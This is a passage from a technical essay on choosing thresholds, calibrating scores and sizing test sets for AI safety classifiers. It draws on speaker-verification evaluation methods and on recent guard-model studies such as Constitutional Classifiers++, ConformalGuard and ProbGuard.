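Anthropic did this with its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that each of two systems refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one, which reads each answer together with its prompt, refused 0.038%.

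These figures are flag rates, so they include any harmful queries that the systems correctly refused. Both are below the budget, which is good for users. But if Anthropic could tolerate 0.1%, it could have lowered both thresholds and probably caught more harmful exchanges. The invented classifier has a detection rate of 46% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 36% at 0.038%.

Anthropic used a different rule in a later two-stage system, where a flag from the first classifier led to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack data, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second check. They didn't assign a numerical weight to either error, but the cost formula would also give a low threshold here, because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing.

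### The case against budgets

Brümmer and colleagues argue that fixing the false alarm rate has no advantages "other than its perceived simplicity". They have several objections.

A threshold set to give a target rate is guaranteed to give exactly that rate only on the data used to set it. In Anthropic's experience, the same 0.1% on WildChat became two different rates in production, one nearly double the other. But a change in the data can also ruin a threshold set by weighing the harm of each kind of error. Brümmer and colleagues acknowledge that no other calibration method offers a guarantee on unseen data either. In their experiments, one speaker verifier had an equal error rate of only about 0.1% on very clean recordings, but its decisions at the Bayes threshold were much worse because its likelihood ratios were wrong for such clean speech.

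They also object that a fixed budget makes results on independent test data hard to report, because both error rates may change on that data. This seems less serious, since a developer can keep the threshold and publish both new rates, which a good report should include anyway. Choosing between two classifiers is harder when one has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, because the choice depends on how much each kind of error matters.

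The most important objection to a false alarm budget is that it still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but leaves that judgment unstated. A badly chosen budget can therefore do the same damage as a badly chosen prior or error weights. Suppose the operator of the invented classifier considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. The Bayes threshold gives a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a miss rate of 23%. In a million conversations, the errors are together as bad as about 35,000 false alarms. A budget of 0.1% raises the miss rate to 54% and the total to the equivalent of about 55,000 false alarms. The operator has far fewer complaints to deal with, but the overall result is worse by their own weighting.

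### The case for budgets

Defenders of budgets can reply that nobody knows the numbers used in the Bayes rule. There is no agreed figure for how many interruptions of chemistry students are as harmful as one successful request for weapon instructions. The prior is also hard to measure, because an operator would have to find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. It can change quickly, for instance when attackers share a new method.

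A false alarm rate is much easier to check. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the flag rate in ordinary use is close to the false alarm rate. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, correct flags can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the flag rate. Brümmer and colleagues note that examples from outside the target class are often easier to collect.

Budgets also make sense when people review the flags. The cost formula gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. But a review team can handle only so many cases a day, and beyond that number each extra false alarm may delay the discovery of something serious. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false alarm rate of 1% sends the team about 500 legitimate emails, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

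These are good reasons to limit false alarms, but the limit still needs an accompanying miss rate. Deciding whether that miss rate is acceptable again means weighing missed detections against false alarms.

### Can an operator guarantee the budget?

ConformalGuard addresses the complaint that a budget holds only on the data used to set it. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a score into a rank among known harmless examples. Bista and colleagues tested it on phishing and spam emails, so the results apply only indirectly to conversations with AI models.

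An operator can first freeze the classifier and score 2,000 legitimate emails it wasn't trained on. For each new email, the operator counts how many of the 2,000 scored at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 2,001. If at most 1% of legitimate emails may be flagged, the operator flags the new email when the result is 0.01 or less, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. A new legitimate email from the same mix is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,001, so its chance of being in the top 20 is just under 1%. Ties can only make a flag less likely.

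The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new legitimate emails are like random draws from the same pool as the 2,000. The scores can follow any distribution.

Bista and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, which tunes the threshold on a separate validation set. They set a target false alarm rate of 1% for both. They used BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, and two general-purpose models, which they simply asked for the probability that an email was phishing. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

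| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarm rate, tuned | False alarm rate, conformal | Detection rate, tuned | Detection rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds stayed within the budget for all three classifiers, while the tuned thresholds for Claude and GPT-4o exceeded it. For BERT, if 2% of emails were unwanted, the conformal threshold would produce 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails instead of 83.

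Claude's fourfold overshoot is hard to explain by chance, though. If its true rate of false alarms were 4%, its threshold should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the budget allowed only 17. More likely, the tuning handled tied scores badly, or the validation emails differed from the test emails. The result is therefore good evidence for checking thresholds on fresh harmless examples, but weaker evidence that the conformal formula itself made the difference.

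The guarantee can also lower the detection rate. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, and none of the possible cut-offs had a false alarm rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. To stay under 1%, the conformal method had to choose the cut-off below this gap, and the detection rate fell to 56.4%. Bista and colleagues say they would reject the classifier for this use. That decision depends on how harmful misses are, a judgement the false alarm budget was supposed to make unnecessary. Averaging three slightly random answers from GPT-4o produced finer scores and raised the detection rate to 73.2%, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

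The guarantee can fail when the threshold is set on emails from one source and applied to emails from another. With BERT, a threshold set on legitimate emails from the Enron company gave a false alarm rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. With GPT-4o, a threshold set on SpamAssassin emails gave a rate of 1.7% on Enron emails. Both rates were over the budget, but no overshoot was reported for the other four combinations of classifier and direction.

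A conformal threshold set on WildChat would not guarantee a safety classifier's false alarm rate on production traffic. The operator would need a sample of harmless conversations from its own service, and a new one whenever the classifier or the users changed. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples. With samples of only 100, their false alarm rate still averaged 0.6%, but it often differed greatly from one sample to another.

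### Who should set the prices?

Brümmer and colleagues have the builder of a speaker verifier supply accurate likelihood ratios and its user supply the prior and the costs. This arrangement suits a bank, which has reasons to take both errors seriously because it loses money when it accepts an impostor and annoys customers when it rejects a real one.

Letting the operator decide how to weigh the two kinds of error suits an AI company less well. The company loses customers when its classifier interrupts harmless work, but the victims of a missed weapons request may never have used its product. A company that counted only its own losses would give misses too little weight. It is probably the best judge of how much harm a false alarm does, but there is a good case for giving a regulator or another outside body some say in how much weight a miss should get.

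Giving all misses the same weight is also too crude. NIST's 2012 formula weighted two groups of false alarms separately, and an operator could similarly give more weight to the more serious misses. The weight of a false alarm should depend on the action the flag triggers. ConformalGuard, for example, refers an email to an analyst if it ranks in the top 10% of legitimate scores, but blocks it automatically only if it ranks in the top 0.5%.

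People who disagree about how heavily to weigh each kind of error may still agree on a threshold if their weights are close enough. The table shows the best threshold for the invented classifier when 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio threshold | Score threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.007% | 79% |
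| 100 | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |

Weighting a miss ten times more heavily lowers the score threshold by about 0.77, and a tenfold increase in the prior would have almost the same effect. It therefore hardly matters whether a miss counts as much as 1,000 or 1,200 false alarms, but the choice between 100 and 10,000 moves the threshold by about 1.5, which greatly changes what the classifier flags.

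Suppose the operator chooses the threshold that would be best if a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If a miss is actually as bad as 10,000, the total loss from errors is about 1.8 times as high as at the best threshold. If a miss is only as bad as 100, the loss is about 2.2 times as high, and the operator would do better to switch the classifier off. A rough estimate of this ratio is useful, but it has to be right to within a factor of ten or so.

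An operator who prefers a false alarm budget can at least work out how many false alarms it implies are as bad as one miss. For the invented classifier, a false alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio threshold of about 118. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 85 false alarms. If 1 in a million is harmful, a miss must be as bad as about 8,500 false alarms. People who can't agree on exactly how bad it is to help someone build a weapon may still agree that it is far worse than interrupting 85 conversations.

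## How well does a classifier perform at a threshold fixed in advance?

The Bayes threshold works only if the scores are true likelihood ratios, and many classifiers don't produce these. A classifier can score every harmful conversation above every harmless one and still make useless decisions at the Bayes threshold. Speech researchers call the ability to rank cases discrimination. Calibration is the separate ability to give scores that users can treat as likelihood ratios.

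### minDCF, actDCF and Cllr

A tester can measure discrimination by calculating the detection cost at every threshold on the test data and keeping the lowest, called the minDCF. This is the detection cost for an operator who knew the test labels when setting the threshold. The actDCF is the detection cost at a threshold fixed before anyone sees the test data, usually the Bayes threshold.

minDCF = the lowest DCF(t) over all thresholds t

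actDCF = DCF(T), where T is fixed in advance

The actDCF can't be lower than the minDCF, and the gap between them is the loss caused by a badly placed threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that a high actDCF alone doesn't show whether a system ranks badly or is badly calibrated. Which problem it has matters to developers, because a simple adjustment to the scores may be enough to fix calibration, while better ranking may take a new model.

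Suppose the Bayes threshold is a likelihood ratio of 10 (a natural logarithm of 2.30). The normalised cost is then the miss rate plus 10 times the false alarm rate, so a classifier that flags nothing has a cost of 1.

| Conversation | Raw score | log(score / (1 − score)) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Harmful | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | −3.89 |

The ranking is perfect, so the minDCF is 0. But an operator who treats the raw scores as log-likelihood ratios will compare them with 2.30, flag nothing and get an actDCF of 1. If the raw scores are probabilities from a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the logit transform converts them to the correct log-likelihood ratios, shown in the last column. Both harmful conversations then score above 2.30, and the actDCF is 0.

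The actDCF checks only one threshold, so it can miss a calibration problem. The invented classifier with the two bell curves shows this. If its operator mistakes the raw scores for log-likelihood ratios, the costs are:

| Likelihood ratio threshold | minDCF | actDCF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

A test at a likelihood ratio of 10 would show no error, but only because the raw and correct scales happen to cross near that point.

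Cllr covers all thresholds at once. It gives every trial a penalty in bits, based on its likelihood ratio (LR), and weights the two classes equally:

Cllr = ½ × (the average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful trials + the average of log₂(1 + LR) over harmless trials)

A harmful conversation with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds a penalty of 0.014 bits, but one with a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7 bits. A classifier that gives every conversation a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. For the four conversations above, Cllr is 0.75 with the raw scores and 0.05 after the logit transform.

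### The best-ranked system in ASVspoof 5 accepted every fake

ASVspoof 5 was the first challenge in its series to report calibration. Its organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were spoofs and that accepting a spoof was ten times as bad as rejecting genuine speech. The normalised cost was therefore 1.9 times the share of genuine speech rejected plus the share of spoofs accepted. A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The same assumptions set the Bayes threshold at a log-likelihood ratio of −0.64, and systems had to accept any recording that scored higher.

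The table shows Wang and colleagues' figures for five of the 34 entries in the open condition, where teams could use models trained on outside data.

| Entry | Equal error rate | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| T13 | 4.50% | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.38 |
| T17 | 5.99% | 0.173 | 1.000 | 2.32 |

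T45 won on minDCF, the official measure. But its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the fixed threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every spoof. If the organisers had ranked the 34 entries by actDCF, T27 would have won, and T45 would have tied with 13 others at exactly 1.000, ahead of only one entry.

T45 would have had the same trouble at many other settings. Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of spoofs from 0.1% to 99.9%, recalculated the threshold each time and plotted the cost. Over much of this range, T45 did no better than a system that accepts or rejects everything. With the challenge's costs, scores between 0 and 1 can separate recordings only if the assumed share of spoofs is between about 9% and 21%. A system with such scores accepts every recording below that range and rejects every recording above it.

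The logit transform greatly reduced T45's detection cost, bringing it closer to the best that T45's ranking allowed. At the challenge's settings, the transform has the same effect as moving the threshold on T45's original scale from −0.64 to 0.345. Wang and colleagues applied it after the challenge and only as a demonstration, so T45 didn't achieve the lower cost with a threshold fixed in advance. But the improvement shows that T45's main problem was the scale of its scores.

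T45's builders broke no rules. The organisers encouraged log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and no transform that preserves the order of the scores can change the minDCF, so the teams had little reason to calibrate. Wang and colleagues say that future editions may use a calibration-sensitive main measure. Safety classifier benchmarks that rank guards by AUC also give developers little reason to calibrate.

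T17 had a high Cllr, but its equal error rate of 6% shows that its ranking was good. Wang and colleagues describe systems with a Cllr of 1 or more as no better than a coin toss, which is true only if someone uses the scores directly as log-likelihood ratios.

### How to calibrate scores

T27 did well because its builders had calibrated it. *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose four results match T27's exactly. The team split the development data in two and compared models on one part. On the other part, which had 23,089 genuine and 80,770 spoofed recordings, they combined three models and calibrated the result by logistic regression.

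Logistic regression calibration replaces each raw score s with a × s + b. The number a stretches or shrinks the scale and b shifts it. To find them, a developer can:

1. Collect labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Choose starting values for a and b, and calculate the new score for every example.
3. Treat the new scores as log-likelihood ratios and calculate the Cllr.
4. Adjust a and b until the Cllr stops falling.
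5. Freeze both numbers and use them for all future scores.

For the classifier with the two bell curves, a large enough sample would give values close to a = 3 and b = −4.5. A raw score of 2.27 then becomes a log-likelihood ratio of 2.31, or a likelihood ratio of about 10, which matches the best threshold in the previous section. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so the minDCF and the equal error rate don't change. The method estimates only two numbers, so it needs fairly little data, but it works well only if a straight line fits well.

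The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) method doesn't assume a straight line. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of harm. Suppose a developer sorts six conversations from the lowest score to the highest and writes 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

The second conversation is harmful but the third, with a higher score, is harmless. This breaks the rule, so the developer pools the two and gives both their average, 0.5. The fourth conversation has a value of 0, which is lower than 0.5, so it joins the pool and the average falls to 1/3. The values now never decrease:

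0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1

Each value is an estimated probability of harm. To get a likelihood ratio, the developer converts the probability to odds and divides by the odds of harm in the whole sample. Half of the six conversations are harmful, so the sample odds are 1 and the three pooled conversations have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The two highest-scoring conversations have an infinite ratio, but two conversations are far too little evidence for that. PAV therefore needs much more data than logistic regression, especially for the highest scores.

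A tester can also use PAV to diagnose poor calibration. Applying it to the test data with the answers known gives the lowest cost that the ranking allows at each threshold, and any cost above that is due to calibration. Wang and colleagues found that T27's costs were close to this limit across the range they plotted. At the challenge's threshold, T27's cost was still almost 50% above its minDCF, so its calibration was good but not perfect.

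A neural network trained to output probabilities should in principle need only a logit transform and a correction for the proportion of each class in its training data to produce calibrated scores. Spoofs outnumber genuine recordings by 8.7 to 1 in the ASVspoof 5 training set, so the correction adds about 2.2 to each score. Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) tried this on two detectors in *WeDefense*, and then added logistic regression fitted on the development set.

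| Detector | actDCF, transform only | actDCF, with logistic regression | Cllr, transform only | Cllr, with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.887 | 0.723 | 5.92 | 0.91 |
| SSL-MHFA | 0.417 | 0.224 | 1.28 | 0.56 |

The transform wasn't enough for either detector. Zhang and colleagues say that overfitting, or a mismatch between training and test data, often destroys calibration. Even with logistic regression, the SSL-MHFA detector's actDCF rose from 0.047 on the development data to 0.224 on the evaluation data. Some of that increase comes from worse ranking, because the detector's equal error rate also rose from 1.2% to 8.1%, and some probably comes from calibration that did not carry over to the new recordings.

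### Expected calibration error

Papers on safety classifiers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by predicted probability, often ten of them, and compares the average prediction in each bin with what actually happened:

ECE = the sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average predicted probability − observed share|

Some papers bin the predicted probability of harm, while others bin the classifier's confidence in its verdict and compare that with its accuracy. Both methods give little weight to bins with few cases, which is a serious weakness when the classifier is looking for rare harms.

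Suppose a classifier gives 999,000 of a million conversations a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and that rate is correct. It gives the other 1,000 a 95% chance, but only 50 of those are harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.001 × 0.90, or 0.09%, which looks almost perfect. Yet these 1,000 are the only conversations the operator is likely to flag, and 950 of them are harmless.

The ECE also depends on the share of harmful items in the test. On a test that is half harmful, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If 1 in 10,000 conversations in live traffic is harmful, a conversation with the same score has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. A low ECE on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that an operator can read the scores as probabilities in live traffic. Cllr doesn't depend on the share of harmful items, because it averages over each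 class separately.

### Calibration in recent safety classifiers

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard meant to produce likelihood ratios directly rather than predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

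The comparison between LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard 8B resembles the one between T27 and T45, but is much less extreme. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3Guard ranked items slightly better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% against 92.7%. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1, 84.9% against 82.8%. The difference was largest on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where Qwen3Guard's area under the curve was 5 points higher but its F1 was almost 9 points lower.

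LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards tested, 8.8% compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. But its design doesn't guarantee good calibration, since its ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 16.0%, more than twice that of Llama Guard 3. Lek and colleagues tested the other guards as released, and logistic regression calibration might have removed much of Qwen3Guard's disadvantage at the fixed threshold.

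Lek and colleagues recognised that the ECE can hide confident mistakes, so they also counted how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a wrong verdict at 60% confidence adds 0.9 to the sum behind the average, and one at 99.99% adds 9.2. Llama Guard 4 evidently made far more mistakes with extreme confidence, which a strict threshold lets through as false alarms.

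Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed *ProbGuard* to predict harm before a model finishes answering. ProbGuard reads the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) during the first few steps of its answer. For training, they had the model complete each answer 16 times, had another model judge the completions, and used the share judged unsafe as the target. If 4 of the 16 were judged unsafe, the target was 25%.

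Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 alternatives on three models and three datasets. After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, ShieldHead had 9.4% and ProbGuard 9.9%. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, ProbGuard's ECE was 2.5%, while the best alternative had 9.8%. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on the same kind of target the test used, while most of the alternatives were built to classify text rather than to forecast how an answer would continue. The targets also depend on a judge that Huang and colleagues trained, which wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers in a separate check.

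Huang and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could stop jailbreaks, but in that test they set every guard's threshold by maximising F1 on held-out examples, not by calculating it from the predicted probabilities and the costs of errors. The study is therefore good evidence that ProbGuard's forecasts match its targets, but it doesn't show that an operator could use those forecasts to set a threshold in advance.

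### When recalibration can't help

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with ResponseGuard, which outputs a probability of harm directly. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds scores by a single number, reduced this to 1.5%. It is logistic regression calibration without the shift b.

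The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Coarse scores caused the same problem for GPT-4o in the phishing tests, but the guard's scores are even coarser. If 5% of harmless items score exactly one, an operator with a 1% limit can't flag any item with that score, even the harmful ones.

T45's scores ranked items well but were on the wrong scale, so a simple transform could correct them. The reasoning guard's scores barely ranked items because many were tied. Logistic regression and PAV can't separate tied items, since they give them the same new score.

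Averaging several runs of the guard could break some ties, as it did for GPT-4o, but it would probably help less here. When Na had the guard redo its reasoning, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images, so most averages would still be zero or one. The result is strong evidence against using this reasoning guard at a strict threshold. It is weaker evidence that ResponseGuard would do well at one, because Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the same 1% budget.

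### When calibration matters little

An operator who needs only one threshold and has plenty of labelled conversations from the service itself can try every threshold on them and keep the best. In that case, only the order of the scores matters. The same is true when the operator sets a threshold to meet a false alarm budget or sends the least certain cases to a reviewer. Na found that ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it deferred the half of cases it was least confident about, and any transform that preserved the order of confidence would give the same result.

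Calibration becomes valuable when the penalties for errors or the prior change. If a harm becomes ten times as common, the likelihood ratio threshold in the earlier example falls from about 10 to about 1. An operator with calibrated scores can make that change immediately. Without them, the operator has to search for a new threshold on labelled examples, which may be scarce if the harm is rare. Calibrated scores also let a company use one classifier in several products with different thresholds, and give a reviewer a meaningful estimate of how strong the evidence is.

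Even an operator who doesn't need calibrated scores should test the chosen threshold on fresh data. The actDCF works for this however the operator chose the threshold, as long as the threshold stays fixed during the test. The minDCF can't reveal an overshoot like Claude Sonnet 4's in the phishing tests, because it replaces the chosen threshold with the one that performs best on the test data.

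## How large and how clean must a test set be to support a very low error rate?

Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in live traffic, or one in 2,000. Checking a rate that low on a test set takes many thousands of harmless conversations, because whether a small test contains two false alarms, one or none is mostly luck. The conversations also have to come from enough different people, and very few of them can be mislabeled.

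### No errors: the rule of three

Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless conversations. If its actual false alarm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

To support a rate of 0.05%, the tester needs at least 6,000 harmless conversations (3 / 0.0005) with no false alarms. Even a perfect result on Safety-Flag's roughly 700 harmless items would only show that the rate is below about 0.43%.

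Many good classifiers would fail the 6,000-conversation test. One with a true rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would flag 1.5 conversations on average, so it has only a 22% chance of flagging none. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the same claim.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless conversations needed | Chance that a classifier with a true rate of 0.025% passes |
|---|---|---|
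| 0 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 39% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 34,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who runs 6,000 conversations, sees one false alarm and then adds 3,500 more to qualify for the second row gives the classifier two chances to pass. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05% would pass about 7.6% of the time that way, instead of 5%.

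### Enough errors: the rule of thirty

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. To estimate the rate itself, Brümmer and de Villiers recommend Doddington's rule of thirty, which is to test until there are at least 30 errors.

When errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the error count is about the square root of the count. For 30 errors that is 5.5, or 18%. About 90% of counts fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which in this case means within 9 errors, or 30%. So a tester who sees 30 errors can be roughly 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Getting within 10% with the same confidence would take about 270 errors.

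| Error rate | Trials needed if there are no errors | Trials needed to expect 30 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

At 0.05%, the tester needs about 60,000 harmless conversations, and would then know only that the rate is probably between 0.035% and 0.065%.

Brümmer and de Villiers want 30 misses as well as 30 false alarms at every operating point of interest. They apply the rule separately to calibration data and test data, so an operator who uses 60,000 harmless conversations to set a threshold needs another 60,000 to test it. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful conversations, each set also needs 600 harmful conversations to produce 30 misses. For a rare and dangerous subject, those 600 may be harder to get than the 60,000 harmless ones, because specialists have to write or find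 them.

Ahmed and Imtiaz use a looser guide, which puts the lowest false match rate a test can measure at roughly 1 divided by the number of impostor trials. At that rate, the test would produce one error on average. Their fingerprint test had 14,400 impostor pairs, so a system with a false match rate of 0.01% would make one or two errors on it. Their face test had two million pairs, so the same rate would produce about 200 errors.

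In NIST's 2010 evaluation, one telephone condition had 29,665 non-target trials, so a system would make only about 3 to 30 false alarms at the rates NIST expected, between 0.01% and 0.1%. Brümmer and de Villiers addressed this shortage of errors by pairing the speakers they had to make many more non-target trials. A hundred speakers form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so the number of trials grows much faster than the number of speakers, but the extra trials reuse the same voices.

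### A million trials from forty people

Both rules assume independent trials. In Ahmed and Imtiaz's voice test, the million impostor pairs came from 4,708 recordings of 40 speakers. Forty people form only 780 pairs, so each pair of people supplied nearly 1,300 trials on average. At a false match rate of 0.001 there are about 1,000 false matches, far more than 30, but two people who sound alike could in principle account for all of them. The published interval for the weaker voice system's true match rate at that threshold is only 0.448 to 0.459. It reflects how much the result would vary with other pairs of recordings from the same 40 people, and the result could vary much more with different people.

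*Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) tested whether some speakers cause more than their share of errors. Sheep are the ordinary majority. Goats are people whom systems often reject when they speak as themselves. Lambs are easy to imitate, so systems tend to accept other people's voices as theirs. Systems also tend to accept wolves as other people. The names only describe how people's normal speech scores, and the wolves weren't trying to imitate anyone.

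The researchers used female speakers from NIST's 1998 evaluation. They kept only test calls made from a different number than the enrolment calls, and used only one type of microphone, to make it less likely that equipment differences would look like voice differences. One system then scored every test recording against every speaker, which gave 399,462 impostor trials. If the speaker made no difference, each person's scores would look like random draws from a common pool. Statistical tests rejected that hypothesis for goats, lambs and wolves at the 1% significance level.

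The most goat-like quarter of the speakers accounted for 75% of the misses. This figure is rough because a 1% miss rate on at most 535 target trials gives at most about five misses. The researchers also ranked the speakers using the same scores that produced the misses, which exaggerates the concentration. The significance tests are better evidence because they used all the scores. Doddington and colleagues mention an analysis of the 1997 evaluation in which different random selections of speakers changed the false alarm rate by a factor of nine at a fixed miss rate.

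They doubted that these are separate kinds of people, and thought it more likely that everyone is goatish, lambish or wolfish to some degree. Some of the differences might come from the type of phone a person used. The cause doesn't matter much when deciding how large a test should be. If something about a person or their phone leads to one error, it is likely to lead to more, so ten trials with one person provide less information than one trial with each of ten people.

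### Resampling by person

An interval has to allow for this. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Significance Test in Speaker Recognition Data Analysis with Data Dependency*, describe a two-layer bootstrap that NIST researchers developed for the purpose:

1. Group the scores by enrolled speaker. Their data had 132 groups of 96 target scores and 130 groups of 244 non-target scores.
2. Draw 132 target groups at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some speakers appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the 130 non-target groups.
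3. Within each group drawn, draw 96 or 244 scores in the same way.
4. Calculate the detection cost from all these scores.
5. Repeat many times. The spread of the results gives the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

Ordinary resampling skips the second step and treats all the scores as one pool. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, compared the methods and found that reusing speakers makes the standard error larger and less stable. Wu and Kacker (2024), in *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence*, write that testers everywhere reuse subjects because they have limited resources and want more samples.

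Grouping trials by enrolled speaker still leaves some dependence between groups, because each impostor trial involves two people. A wolf, an impostor whose voice is often accepted as other people's, can cause false alarms in many groups. To account for both people in each trial, a tester can draw people at random and use only the trials between those drawn.

When two systems take the same test, correlation between their errors can make a real difference easier to detect. Suppose one classifier makes 30 false alarms on 60,000 conversations and another makes 24. If the results were independent, the difference of 6 would have a standard error of √(30 + 24), or 7.3, and could easily be due to chance. But if all 24 of the second classifier's false alarms are among the first's 30, the two disagree on only six conversations, and the standard error is √6, or 2.4. The difference is then probably real.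 The 2012 paper by Wu and colleagues includes the correlation between two systems in its significance test for this reason.

### How badly can pair counts mislead?

*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) measured what happens when an operator sets a threshold as if all pairs were independent. The experiments used images of objects, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, so the results apply to voices only by analogy. But the systems compare embeddings and apply a threshold, much as speaker verification does.

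In each run, Khazem drew a set of identities with one image each, formed all the impostor pairs and used them to set a threshold for a target false accept rate. A common statistical bound, which treats pairs as independent, should keep the true rate below the target in 95% of runs. It failed in about 8% of runs with 30 identities or fewer, about 42% with 3,000 or more, and 55% in the worst setting. Adding identities made the bound less reliable because the number of pairs grew much faster than the information in them. Without the bound, choosing the threshold that gave the target rate on the sampled pairs led to false accept rates of up to 2.87 times the target.

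Khazem also gives a formula for how many independent trials the pairs are worth. Let m be the number of identities, α the false accept rate, and κ the variance of the false accept rate between identities, divided by the square of its average. If every identity is equally easy to confuse with others, κ is 0. For small α, the pairs are worth approximately:

effective trials = (m(m − 1) / 2) / (1 + 2(m − 2) × κ × α)

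With 1,000 identities there are 499,500 pairs, so a false accept rate of 0.01% gives about 50 false accepts. At that rate, Khazem measured values of κ from 4.9 to 76. The pairs are therefore equivalent to about 250,000 independent trials in the best case and 31,000 in the worst. In that worst case, the 50 false accepts are equivalent to about three independent ones, well short of thirty.

Resampling by identity worked much better, but only with enough errors. When at least ten false accepts were expected among the calibration pairs, it missed the target in about 6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. With one to ten expected, it missed in 21%. With fewer than one, it nearly always missed, because resampling can't produce errors that aren't in the data.

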